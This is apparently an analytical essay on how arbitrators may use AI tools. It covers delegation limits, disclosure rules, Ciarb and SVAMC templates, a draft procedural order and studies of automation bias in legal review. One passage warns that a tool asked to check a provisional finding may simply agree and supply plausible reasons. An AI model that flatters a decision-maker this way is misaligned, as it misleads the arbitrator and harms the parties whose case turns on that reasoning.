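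It is better to ban arbitrators from asking an AI tool for its verdict, even after they have written a complete finding. Asking is useless unless the answer could change the arbitrator's mind, and in that case the tool's verdict is part of how the arbitrator reached the decision, though neither side had a chance to respond to it. An arbitrator would also find it hard to show afterwards that the finding came first. The ban does treat an arbitrator who reads the answer and changes nothing the same as one who asked first and copied it, although it is hard to argue that the tool decided anything in the first case.

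An arbitrator who wants a second opinion for good reasons can get most of the benefit by giving the tool a provisional conclusion, for instance that the steel was below grade, and asking for the best arguments against it. This is one of the uses of AI most likely to improve an award. Mondaq accepts it as help if the arbitrator then assesses the arguments independently. It does not fit the tiers well, because the tool is evaluating an argument, which the proposal defines as decisional work, but the arbitrator already has a view and is looking for reasons to give it up.

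If the arbitrator asks whether the conclusion is right, however, the tool may simply agree and give plausible reasons. Mondaq warns that such an answer may reinforce an initial view even where the legal reasoning is weak, and that it is not enough to check that the cited cases exist. Ciarb advises arbitrators to keep their judgement free from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. Asking only for objections reduces this risk. If an objection is new to the case and persuades the arbitrator, the tribunal should put it to the parties, as it would any other new point.

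Addleshaw Goddard quotes guidance for judges in England and Wales that accepts generative AI as "a potentially useful secondary tool". But according to Freshfields, the UK guidance also cautions against relying on AI for legal analysis.

### Damages and witnesses

The arithmetic in a damages calculation is mechanical, and the ICC already lets secretaries correct calculation errors. Choosing the assumptions requires judgment. Suppose the plant claims for 200 days of lost production at $40,000 a day, or $8 million. If it could have run at 60% of capacity during the repairs, the loss falls to $3.2 million. The $4.8 million difference depends on that one assumption, on which the parties' experts probably disagree.

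A tribunal can let software do the multiplication once it has fixed the number of days, the daily value and the capacity. If it instead uploads the expert reports and asks for the loss, the tool will choose all three figures and may not make clear that it has done so. SVAMC's draft treats calculating damages with AI as improper unless the user discloses it and provides the information needed to assess the output critically. A spreadsheet with visible formulas meets the second requirement, unlike a chatbot's paragraph that ends in a total.

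Ciarb says AI that detects conflicting statements may offer an "objective means" of finding patterns and disparities in large amounts of text. Such a tool can reliably detect that the plant's engineer dated the first rust to April in a written statement and to May at the hearing. The tribunal has to judge whether the witness made a slip, lied or sensibly corrected the date. A credibility score would include that judgement but show only a number. Under the three-tier proposal, rating a witness counts as weighing evidence and so falls in the decisional tier.

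The timing of a search for contradictions also matters. SVAMC's draft lets counsel use AI to find inconsistencies in witness statements and to prepare cross-examination questions. The witness can then explain the inconsistency at the hearing. If an arbitrator first runs the same search while writing the award, the witness has no chance to explain. A tribunal that uses such a tool should run it before the hearing and ask the witness about the results.

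Addleshaw Goddard object to a tribunal asking AI to explain a technical term when it could ask the parties or their experts, because this interferes with the parties' right to present their case. SVAMC's draft allows arbitrators to use AI to simplify technical concepts when preparing questions for the hearing. These positions can be reconciled if the arbitrator then puts those questions to the experts. For example, engineers compare stainless steels by a number that estimates their resistance to pitting, a kind of corrosion. An arbitrator can ask a chatbot what the number means, then ask both corrosion experts whether 40 is high enough for warm seawater. But if the chatbot's answer also includes a claim that 40 is enough, and the arbitrator never raises it with the experts, the tool may have settled a point on which they disagree.

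### Drafting the background and the reasons

SVAMC's draft allows an arbitrator to produce a first draft of the procedural history with AI and then correct it against the sources. This part of an award is mostly routine, and the parties can easily spot a mistake in it. The factual background is riskier because a contested fact can slip into it unnoticed. For example, both sides may accept that a plant complained about rust in June, but whether it first complained in June may decide whether it gave notice in time. Software summarizing a long file can easily add the word "first" without a tired arbitrator noticing. The safest background section states as fact only what both sides accept and attributes everything else to the party that asserts it.

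The three-tier proposal forbids the use of AI to generate any of the award's reasoning. Addleshaw Goddard support this view, describing drafting as an integral part of how a decision-maker thinks. SVAMC was more permissive. The commentary in its draft allows an arbitrator to draft a decision with generative AI, but not to simply reproduce the output without making sure that it reflects the arbitrator's personal and independent analysis.

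Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Draft to Published Version* compares that draft with the text of April 2024. SVAMC added the sentence on independent analysis to Guideline 6 itself, which the post takes as a sign that the arbitrator's obligation to draft awards is important. That reads too much into the sentence, which concerns analysis and does not mention drafting. The AAA's *2025 Future Dispute Resolution Conference Report* (2025) records a panel that took a position between these two. It separated routine productivity tools from those that shape legal reasoning or draft award text, but one speaker's objection was to signing an AI-drafted award without making sure that the tribunal had not delegated the decision.

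The proposal is strict partly because it relies on the ICC's list of tasks for secretaries, which lets them draft only the factual portions of an award. At the LCIA, however, the parties can agree to let a secretary write a first draft of the whole award. If the rules on secretaries apply to tasks and not to persons, LCIA parties should also be able to agree to let AI write a first draft of the reasons, under the same supervision. The author would reject this on the ground that parties cannot consent to delegating decisional work. The National Academy of Arbitrators is less strict. According to Mondaq, its opinion allows AI to assist with a decision-making function if both parties consent.

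Whichever view is right, an arbitrator who uses AI to write up reasons can write down the reasons for the result before opening the tool, then compare the draft with that note. Any reason that appears only in the draft came from the software, and the arbitrator should check it against the evidence before keeping it.

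## Agreements, disclosure and checking during a case

The parties to the pump case cannot see which of these tasks an arbitrator gives to software. They will learn which ones their tribunal considers acceptable to delegate only if someone raises the subject, preferably before any arbitrator uses an AI tool on the file.

### Raising AI at the first conference

The first case management conference, where the tribunal and counsel settle the timetable and procedure, is the natural occasion to address AI. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explains that under the ICC's 2026 Rules the conference is still mandatory but terms of reference no longer are. An ICC tribunal that wants written provisions on AI will therefore usually put them in its first procedural order. Mondaq's *Consideration Of Artificial Intelligence In Arbitration Terms Of Reference* describes terms of reference as in essence a contract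 between the parties and the arbitrators, so an AI clause in them binds everyone who signs. By contrast, the tribunal can usually amend its own procedural order.

Arbitrators should discuss their use of AI with each other before they raise it with counsel. Ciarb advises each member of a tribunal to consult the others about any AI tool they use in the case. If the presiding arbitrator in the pump case followed this advice, the plant's nominee would learn about the chatbot. English law on secretaries does not guarantee that.

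The tribunal should next check whether the arbitration clause mentions AI and, if it does not, ask the parties for their views. VIAC suggests also discussing how AI might affect the timetable and costs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises counsel to ask which tool the tribunal will use, for what task, and how it will verify the output. Many lawyers would hesitate to ask, so the presiding arbitrator should put AI use on the agenda and answer these questions without being asked.

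### Ciarb's template agreement

The parties can also settle the matter between themselves. Ciarb's template can stand alone or form part of the arbitration clause.

| Clauses | Who must comply | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | Parties, counsel and experts | They may use AI, but only the tools and for the activities that the parties list. Ciarb suggests research, document review, searching for inaccuracies, formatting and improving language. |
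| 7 | Parties, counsel and experts | They announce the tool, its version and its intended use, try to understand its biases, verify its output before filing, correct errors they find later, avoid misleading output and protect confidential data. |
| 8 | Parties | The tribunal may investigate any use of AI and appoint experts to help. The parties cooperate, for example by disclosing their prompts. |
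| 9 | Parties and counsel | They may still use AI privately if this does not interfere with the proceedings and the local courts generally allow it. |
| 10 | Tribunal | It may use any tool it considers appropriate, but must disclose the use in advance, analyse the case itself, verify the output and keep the decision. |
| 11 | Everyone | Ciarb's guideline serves as guiding principles and prevails over the agreement. |

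Parties should not sign this agreement without changes. Clauses 5 and 6 limit the parties to a list of tools, while clause 10 lets the tribunal choose its own. If the plant and the pump maker have agreed on one secure platform for the maintenance logs, they will want the arbitrators to use it too.

Ciarb's suggested activities also leave out summarising and drafting, so parties who adopt the list as it stands prohibit two of the most common uses, except where clause 9 protects them as private. Mondaq points out that Ciarb does not define private use. A lawyer who uses AI to organise internal notes is clearly within it, but a lawyer who drafts a submission with AI may not be. (Clause 9 also refers to "this procedural order", although it sits in an agreement.)

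The duty in clause 10 to disclose "any AI Tools" carries the most risk, because Ciarb's definition of a tool is broad enough to include a modern spellchecker. Rodríguez (2026), in *Where is the Line?*, raises the possibility that an arbitrator who breaks an agreed duty of disclosure puts the award at risk even if the AI did only mechanical work. The UNCITRAL Model Law, on which many countries base their arbitration statutes, lets a court set aside an award when the procedure departed from the parties' agreement. A short list of exempt tools would remove most of this risk.

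It is also unclear whether a party can stop the tribunal from using a tool. Clause 10 contains no right to object. Paragraph 9.1 of the guideline advises arbitrators not to use a tool if the parties disagree about it, and clause 11 gives the guideline priority. But paragraph 9.1 applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", and clause 10 may be such an agreement. One added sentence would settle this. Because the arbitrators do not sign the template, they should also confirm in their first order that they accept it.

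### Model orders, long and short

The SVAMC model clause is a single sentence in which the tribunal and the parties agree to apply the SVAMC guidelines as guiding principles for all participants. Ciarb's short-form order does much the same for its own guideline. Neither sets out a procedure that someone could fail to follow, but they also settle little. A party that wants to know whether the tribunal will use AI to summarise its submissions must still work out what the underlying guideline implies.

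Ciarb's long-form order applies to "High Risk AI Use", meaning any use that risks breaching confidentiality, compromising data security, materially damaging the integrity of the procedure, or introducing a non-human influence on the award. Under paragraph 2, a participant who makes such use must promptly identify the tool, the document or activity, and any passages that a generative tool drafted. The participant must also certify that no confidential information reached an unauthorised party. Under paragraph 3, if the use concerns a party's submission or expert report, the other side has seven days to comment, followed by seven days for a reply.

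Parties may act first and disclose promptly afterwards, but under paragraph 4 the tribunal must ask first:

1. The tribunal gives written notice of the tool and the specific use.
2. The parties have 14 days to file briefs, and either may request a hearing by telephone or video.
3. Within 14 days of the hearing, the tribunal may issue a written decision to go ahead, setting out how it will reduce the risks the parties identified.
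4. If it does not issue a decision in time, it must refrain.

Suppose the pump contract had named the ICC, and the tribunal decided after the last submission that it wanted an AI summary of the expert evidence. If the hearing was a week after the briefs, the decision on permission could come on day 35. The ICC expects the draft award within about three months, so the tribunal could spend more than a third of that time getting permission to use a tool meant to save time. Mondaq warns that a party seeking delay could turn these steps into satellite disputes. A tribunal can largely avoid this delay by giving notice at the start of the case of every use it foresees, because the 35 days then run alongside the first submissions.

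The order has two other weaknesses. The tribunal's 14 days run from the hearing, so there is no clear deadline if nobody requests a hearing. The tribunal may also go ahead over an objection, although the guideline that paragraph 1 adopts advises against this. The order's specific procedure would probably prevail over the guideline, which the order adopts only as guidance.

### Choosing a tool

An arbitrator who pastes the plant's maintenance logs into an AI tool gives them to whoever runs it. Ciarb recommends considering whether the tool has been vetted, whether its privacy and security standards are sufficient, and whether the model is open or closed. It also warns that one application can rely on several tools and platforms, so companies other than the one named on the product may also hold the data. The SCC Arbitration Institute encourages tribunals to find out how a tool uses what they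 enter.

The arbitrator needs to read the provider's terms to find out whether the provider trains its models on the input, how long it keeps the input, which other companies process it, and whether it will delete everything when the case ends. A consumer account and a business account for the same chatbot can differ on all of these.

Ciarb's template asks the parties to redact or anonymise material where appropriate, but removing names alone does not always hide who they are. People in the industry could identify a dispute about twelve high-pressure pumps at a Chilean desalination plant without seeing either company's name.

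American courts have started to rule on confidentiality and privilege when litigants use AI. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In International Arbitration* reports that a federal court in Colorado prohibited uploads of confidential information to platforms without contractual safeguards. A federal court in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered documents generated with AI. A court in northern California protected the prompts that counsel wrote, but found that counsel had partly waived the protection by using the outputs offensively. These rulings concern litigants, but they also matter to anyone who signs clause 8 of Ciarb's agreement, under which parties may have to disclose their prompts. The parties should add a term stating that such disclosure does not waive privilege.

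*KI im Schiedsverfahren*, by the German law firm Noerr, allows arbitrators to use AI on several conditions, including that they keep both the proceedings and their deliberations confidential. If the presiding arbitrator asks a chatbot for the best objections to a provisional finding against the pump maker, the provider's servers hold a record of which way the tribunal is leaning months before the parties know it. The parties' consent to the tool does not fully resolve the problem, because the other arbitrators also have an interest in keeping their discussions secret.

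### Checking output and keeping a record

The SCC asks tribunals for "an appropriate level of review and verification" before they use any AI output, and Ciarb wants arbitrators to verify it independently. Suppose an AI summary of the hearing includes the sentence "The plant's engineer accepted that staff bypassed the filters in March", with a reference to the transcript. The arbitrator opens that page, reads the surrounding questions, and finds within two minutes that the engineer accepted this had happened on only one afternoon, which could change who wins.

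This works only if the tool gives a reference for each statement, so an arbitrator should choose one that does, and find the source of any sentence without a reference or delete it. A California bill, SB 574, contains a similar rule. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, if a tool cannot cite independently verifiable sources, an arbitrator must not assume that the sources exist or that the tool describes them accurately.

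Neither of Ciarb's templates requires an arbitrator to record these checks or the AI use itself. The best model for such a record is SVAMC's list of details that may help others evaluate an output. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, these include the tool's name, version and settings and a short description of how the person used it. Freshfields notes that they also include the prompts. An arbitrator should save the output as well, because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day.

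A log mostly protects the arbitrator who keeps it. If the pump maker later alleges that software decided the case, a dated note of the arbitrator's reasons, followed by a prompt asking for objections to them, is strong evidence that it did not. Without a log, the arbitrator has only a denial, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe that a denial becomes part of the evidence on a challenge if the award seems to contradict it. The log also contains confidential material, so the arbitrator should keep a secure copy and have the provider delete its own. The English Arbitration Act gives a losing party 28 days to challenge an award, but a dispute about enforcement in Chile could come much later, so the arbitrator should keep the copy until any such dispute is over.

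### Whether arbitrators must tell the parties

Gabriel and Latzel know of no scholar who considers AI-assisted drafting inadmissible when AI is not used for the part of the award that decides the case. They find that the remaining debate is over whether arbitrators must disclose that they used AI.

The strictest duties come from Ciarb's templates, which apply only where adopted. California's bill would impose a narrower duty by statute, barring arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information outside the record without first making appropriate disclosures to the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reports that the State Assembly passed the bill by 75 votes to none on 31 August 2026 and sent it to the governor. On 2 October, GovBuddy's bill tracker, *SB 574* (2026), still described it as a proposed law.

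| Text | What the arbitrator should disclose | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Ciarb template agreement | Any AI tool, before using it | Required if the parties sign it |
| Ciarb long-form order | Any high-risk use, before starting it | Required if the tribunal makes the order |
| California SB 574 | AI-generated information outside the record | Would be required by statute |
| AAA-ICDR guidance | Generative AI that materially affects the process or the reasoning | Expected of its arbitrators |
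| Ciarb guideline | Any AI tool, with a chance to oppose it | Encouraged |
| SCC guide | AI used to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law | Encouraged |
| KCAB rules | The use of AI tools by any party or arbitrator, as a topic for discussion | Encouraged |
| SVAMC guidelines | Nothing as a general matter | Case by case |
| VIAC note | Whatever the arbitrators consider relevant and necessary | Their discretion, but the parties may comment on what they disclose |

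In its part on the parties' use of AI, Ciarb's guideline states that disclosure "may be required". The guideline is easy to confuse with its two templates, which are stricter. *Artificial Intelligence In International Arbitration* incorrectly states that the guideline requires disclosure where AI may affect the evidence or the outcome.

SVAMC's 2023 draft would have called for disclosure in some circumstances, including where AI might affect the outcome. Freshfields' *AI and arbitration* reports that some practitioners saw this as a basic protection of fairness, while others predicted long, costly disputes and a new delaying tactic. Under the final text of April 2024, disclosure is generally unnecessary.

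The first argument for disclosure is consent. The parties chose three people, and they cannot agree to a change in how those people work unless they know about it. The SCC adds that disclosure may help to protect the right to be heard and to keep the tribunal within its mandate. The parties may also know something useful to the tribunal. If the tribunal announces that it will search the maintenance logs with a certain tool, the plant's lawyers can warn it that a third of the logs are handwritten and badly scanned. If they learn about the tool only after the award, the same information becomes a ground for complaint. A party that discovers the use by accident will also suspect that the arbitrator hid it for a reason.

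The secrecy of deliberations, which opponents of disclosure cite, is a good reason to withhold prompts, because they can reveal what an arbitrator was thinking. But disclosing the name of the tool and its task reveals no more than an LCIA tribunal does when it asks the parties to approve a secretary's duties, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them.

A second objection is that routine tools need no notice. Rodríguez thinks a duty to disclose every use of AI would be unduly burdensome and perhaps unenforceable, since AI ranges from spellcheckers to large language models. That is right, and it is a sufficient reason to reject the broad duty in Ciarb's template agreement. But Rodríguez also argues that an arbitrator who decides alone, outlines the decision and supervises AI in writing a first draft need not disclose the AI's role unless the parties have agreed otherwise. This argument relies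 on the common practice of letting secretaries draft awards under the tribunal's instructions. As Rodríguez notes, tribunals normally record that practice in the terms of reference or a procedural order, so the parties already know about the secretary. The comparison therefore supports telling the parties about AI drafting too.

Disclosure rules for judges may not suit arbitrators, because litigants do not choose their judge for personal qualities and can usually appeal. California, for example, leaves individual judges to decide case by case whether to disclose that they used AI for public-facing content, according to Freshfields' *Principles guiding the use of AI in arbitral proceedings*.

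Laird and Riveira (2026), in *Considerations In Building Guardrails For AI Use In Arbitration*, argue that arbitrators must disclose their use of AI to protect their awards. The hardest objection to answer is a tactical one from Rodríguez, who warns that a missed disclosure could itself endanger an award. Both can be true, because the danger arises when an arbitrator forgets a required disclosure. The duty to disclose should therefore cover few enough uses that a careful arbitrator will not overlook one.

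The AAA-ICDR's test of material effect is narrow, but it depends on a judgment the arbitrator is badly placed to make. An arbitrator whose AI summary left out the footnote about unfiltered seawater does not know that anything is missing, and would honestly report that the summary had no material effect. A disclosure duty based on the task avoids this problem, because an arbitrator knows whether a tool summarised a submission. Panellists at a 2025 AAA-ICDR conference took a similar view. They thought tribunals should disclose intended use at the outset and step back if the parties object, but that routine productivity tools need not trigger the same obligations.

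A right to object lets a party keep a useful tool from the tribunal for no good reason. If that happens, the tribunal reads the submissions and writes the summary itself, which takes more time and money but harms nobody's case.

### A first order for an ICC or LCIA case

An ICC tribunal can make an order on AI under Articles 20 and 23(2), after consulting the parties, and an LCIA tribunal can rely on its general power over procedure. Either could adopt wording like this today:

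> 1. Each arbitrator will decide every issue personally. No arbitrator will delegate a decision, or the reasoning for it, to any person or technology.
> 2. The arbitrators and any secretary may use AI without notice to search the record or legal databases, transcribe, translate for general understanding, format, correct language, and check citations and arithmetic.
> 3. Before using generative AI to summarise submissions or evidence, prepare a chronology or draft any part of an order or award, the tribunal will tell the parties which tool it will use, for what task, and how it will check the output. If a party objects within seven days, with or without reasons, the tribunal will do that task without generative AI.
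> 4. No arbitrator will ask an AI tool which party should succeed on an issue or whether a witness is credible.
> 5. If an AI tool produces a fact, authority or argument that is not in the record, the tribunal will invite the parties' comments before relying on it.
> 6. No participant will enter confidential material from this case into an AI tool unless the provider has agreed by contract to keep it confidential, not to train on it, and to delete it on request.
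> 7. Each arbitrator will keep a confidential record of every use under paragraph 3, including the prompts and outputs. The award will list the uses that the tribunal told the parties about.
> 8. A party that believes an arbitrator has departed from this order must object within 14 days of learning the relevant facts.

Paragraph 3 replaces the briefs and hearing in Ciarb's long-form order with a veto that a party can exercise by sending one email. The tribunal can give a single notice at the first conference covering every use of AI it expects to make. Paragraph 2 protects an arbitrator who forgets to mention a spellchecker. Paragraph 8 makes it harder for a losing party to save a complaint for after the award, though it cannot bind a court.

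The parties should sign paragraph 1 as an agreement and leave the rest as an order. Departing from an agreed procedure can endanger an award, which is appropriate for a breach of paragraph 1 but not for a late notice about a chronology. A losing party may still argue that both sides agreed to the whole order by accepting it at the conference. The tribunal can weaken that argument by recording that paragraphs 2 to 8 are its own directions and that it may change them.

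An LCIA tribunal could include paragraph 6 in its directions on information security. If a secretary will use generative AI, the tribunal should list this use among the tasks it asks the parties to approve. An ICC tribunal should expect to revisit its order soon. Bolado reported that the ICC's protocol on AI was close to publication, and it may recommend different wording.

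## How well arbitrators can check AI output

That order, like most of the guidance behind it, relies on arbitrators to check what a tool produces. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which arbitrators decided a case with AI help, so the evidence on how well they check is indirect. It comes from studies of judges, law students and members of the public, and from older experiments on how arbitrators decide without AI.

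*Trust, but verify* (2026), from the Indian legal news site SCC Online, reports a conference speaker's remark that some barristers and arbitrators have AI summarise the submissions before they consider a matter. An arbitrator who does this first learns about the dispute from the AI's summary.

### How advice influences a decision

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that automation bias is most harmful when people accept a wrong recommendation on a task they would have got right alone. Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information, whether or not it is accurate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, treats anchoring as one aspect of automation bias. Automation bias can even lead people to abandon a correct first judgement after they see a wrong answer from a machine.

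Researchers measure the effect with the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by the gap between the advice and the person's first estimate. Suppose an arbitrator puts the plant's lost production at $4 million, a tool calculates $8 million, and the arbitrator settles on $5 million. The arbitrator has moved $1 million across a gap of $4 million, so the weight is 0.25. Moving towards the tool's figure can be justified, since the tool may have found something the arbitrator missed, but it is a problem if the arbitrator has no reason for it that could go in the award. An arbitrator who sees the $8 million before making a first estimate cannot tell how much it influenced the result.

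Ciarb warns arbitrators who rely on AI about "affirmational authority bias" and "cognitive inertia", but does not define either term. The first presumably means agreeing with a source because it seems authoritative, and the second means sticking with a view once it has formed. Ciarb's remedy is for arbitrators to take responsibility for the outcome and reasoning of their decisions. That may make some arbitrators more careful, but a person can sincerely accept responsibility for a finding without noticing that it is wrong.

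*Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, by Franck, van Aaken and colleagues, reports experiments in which international arbitrators, working without AI, were prone to anchoring and to framing, where the wording of a problem changes the answer. They often decided by intuition, but generally did at least as well as judges. *Are Arbitrators Human?* (Helm, Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2016) tested elite arbitrators and found them about as vulnerable to such errors as judges.

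Experiments with the public suggest how strongly AI can influence people's answers. GIPA's *The evidence underneath*, a summary of recent research, describes a 2026 study by Shaw and Nave, who gave nearly 1,400 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. With a tool that is right nine times in ten, the average user would gain 21 points overall but still do worse on the questions the tool got wrong. In an arbitration, one party would bear that loss, and better results in other people's cases would not help it.

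Better average accuracy is not guaranteed either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants decided pretrial cases with and without a computer's risk score. The score did not improve their accuracy, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

Professional judges may be harder to influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing rulings. But a judge can set aside a risk score, while an arbitrator can't set aside a 12-page summary if it is most of what they know about the case.

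### Trials with law students and judges

The trial by Worledge and colleagues gives the clearest measure of what human review adds. Courts in Los Angeles handle thousands of requests for judgment from companies that buy unpaid debts, and most of the people they pursue never respond. The researchers built an AI assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to highlighted lines in the file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant.

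The students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and 25.9% faster. The table shows how often each group was right, and how often the assistant was right on its own.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
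| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six requirements, students using the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the seventh, they were two points less accurate. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on issues that unaided students got right.

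These were favourable conditions for checking. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, the files averaged 55 pages, and a student could compare each recommendation with a highlighted line. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. They were smaller and less certain for questions about the chain of ownership, which take more reasoning. In the pump case, an arbitrator could check in the same way whether the plant gave notice of the rust before the contractual deadline, but no highlighted line will settle whether the steel was fit for warm seawater.

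Another trial tested whether people who start with AI understand less. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 law students five sources on an unfamiliar area of law, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account of the study. Half the students wrote a memo on the rule with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half wrote it without AI. All then answered comprehension questions and wrote a second memo applying the law to new facts, both without AI. They then had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

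The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas gives the two groups' comprehension scores as 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six, so the AI group understood about as much as the other. The AI group also wrote better second memos, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memos. The AI had probably given the students better notes to work from without improving their judgement.

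The revision stage is more worrying for arbitrators. Weak memos improved, but strong ones tended to get worse, and an experienced arbitrator's draft on a familiar point is more likely to resemble the strong ones. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) had found a similar pattern with GPT-4, which helped the weakest students most and made the best ones do worse.

In the largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, and training in its use. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the course. A district with the median level of exposure to judges who had both the assistant and the training resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals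 fell slightly.

This is good evidence that judges can work faster with AI without obvious harm, but appeals are a poor measure of hidden mistakes, because litigants only appeal errors they suspect. The chat logs are more useful. The targeted training shifted judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Still, The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that about a fifth of requests asked JudgeGPT to evaluate decisions or draft reasoning. The three-tier proposal on Wolters Kluwer's blog would forbid arbitrators from making such requests.

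### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

The error rates that lawyers usually quote come from Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, for which Stanford researchers tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. Commercial tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, and general-purpose chatbots did so for 58% to 82%. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about these figures because the researchers tested older versions of the tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) still repeats them, which suggests that no newer test has replaced them. More recently, on one narrow task, the Los Angeles assistant was wrong on 2% to 13% of its recommendations, depending on the requirement. It ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

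AI errors still reach the courts. LLRX reports that in April 2026 a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief that counsel had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI hallucinations held 1,598 cases on 9 June 2026, according to the Law Gazette (2026). *From Process to Evidence* puts the number above 2,293. These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a mistake or with one that went unnoticed.

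Most of those cases involve fabricated material such as invented citations, which are the easiest errors to find because an arbitrator can look up whether a precedent exists. A real precedent that does not fit the facts takes longer to notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested older models on the exam for Poland's public procurement adjudicators and found that they often relied on case law that did not match the case in front of them.

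As tools improve, users see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The survey can't prove that seeing fabricated citations caused students to check more, since careful students also find more errors. But if it did, few people will learn from experience to check a tool that rarely fails.

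Suppose an old tool makes a serious error in 20 of every 100 summaries. The arbitrator has learned to distrust it and catches 18 of the errors, so two get through. A new tool makes a serious error in only 2 of every 100 summaries, but after forty clean summaries the arbitrator starts to skim and catches only one error in ten. On average, 1.8 errors per 100 summaries now get through, so the awards hardly improve even though the tool makes a tenth as many errors.

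On these assumptions, the new tool gives the parties slightly fewer errors in less time. But the arbitrator used to catch 90% of the errors and now catches 10%, so the quality of the result depends almost entirely on the software. The arbitrator could still truthfully say that they review every summary. Both arrangements would therefore satisfy a rule that requires review, although the arbitrator has much less control with the new tool.

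*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops whose participants were told that organisations use AI only where it is very good at its task, so its remaining errors are very difficult for an overseer to detect. Those errors are also likely to be subtle, such as the uncited email that checking a sample of the search results would almost certainly miss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who reviewed output from a system they knew to be right most of the time, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is not simple.

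### Ways to keep the review independent

An arbitrator can form a view before seeing the tool's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-review software that shows reviewers the AI's evaluation only after they finish their own, then displays the two side by side. This design is sensible, but it is not evidence that forming a view first works. People may still abandon a correct first judgement, so a note of the reasons, written before opening the tool, is as useful here as it is in drafting.

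The Minnesota results also suggest that forming a view before using AI is not decisive. Students who started with AI understood the law as well as the others, perhaps because they had the five sources in front of them and up to 75 minutes for the memo. An arbitrator who reads an AI summary and then the full submissions may do equally well, while one who forms a view from a quick skim before using AI gains little from doing so.

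There is better evidence for reading the primary documents. *Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, reports an experiment with 206 law students in which some received AI summaries of legal complaints and others received the complaints with passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut the time taken by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier work which found that free-form explanations from an AI can make people rely more on its wrong answers, while explanations that let them check the evidence can reduce this reliance.

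An arbitrator who wants to save time on a 400-page submission should prefer a tool that highlights passages in the original to one that summarizes it. But highlighting has the same problem as a summary if the arbitrator reads only the highlighted passages.

There is less evidence that asking an AI tool for the opposing case helps, since none of these trials tested it, but there is good reason to expect some benefit. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked five AI systems whether a party should break a contract when a better opportunity came along and it could fully compensate the other side. Without further instructions, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* compares choosing a model to choosing an arbitrator. An arbitrator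 who consults one model may mistake its view of contract law for the law itself, and asking for the contrary argument would at least show that the point is open.

The parties' lawyers have already written two opposing cases and had every reason to write them well. An opposing case written by AI therefore adds most on points that first appear in the arbitrator's own draft, which neither side has seen.

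The Minnesota researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when they are tired. An arbitrator whose ICC award is late and whose fee is shrinking is likely to be both rushed and tired, which is also when a chatbot's finished draft is most attractive. Training may also help. In Pakistan, it changed which tasks judges gave to AI, and arbitral institutions could offer similar training at low cost.

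### The mistakes arbitrators make without AI

The evidence above compares people who use AI with an ideal reviewer, but people who decide without AI also fall well short of that ideal. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* reports survey experiments in which professional arbitrators tended to favour the party that had appointed them. *Man and machine* lists studies that found confirmation bias, anchoring and hindsight bias in judges, and extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though courts assign those cases at random.

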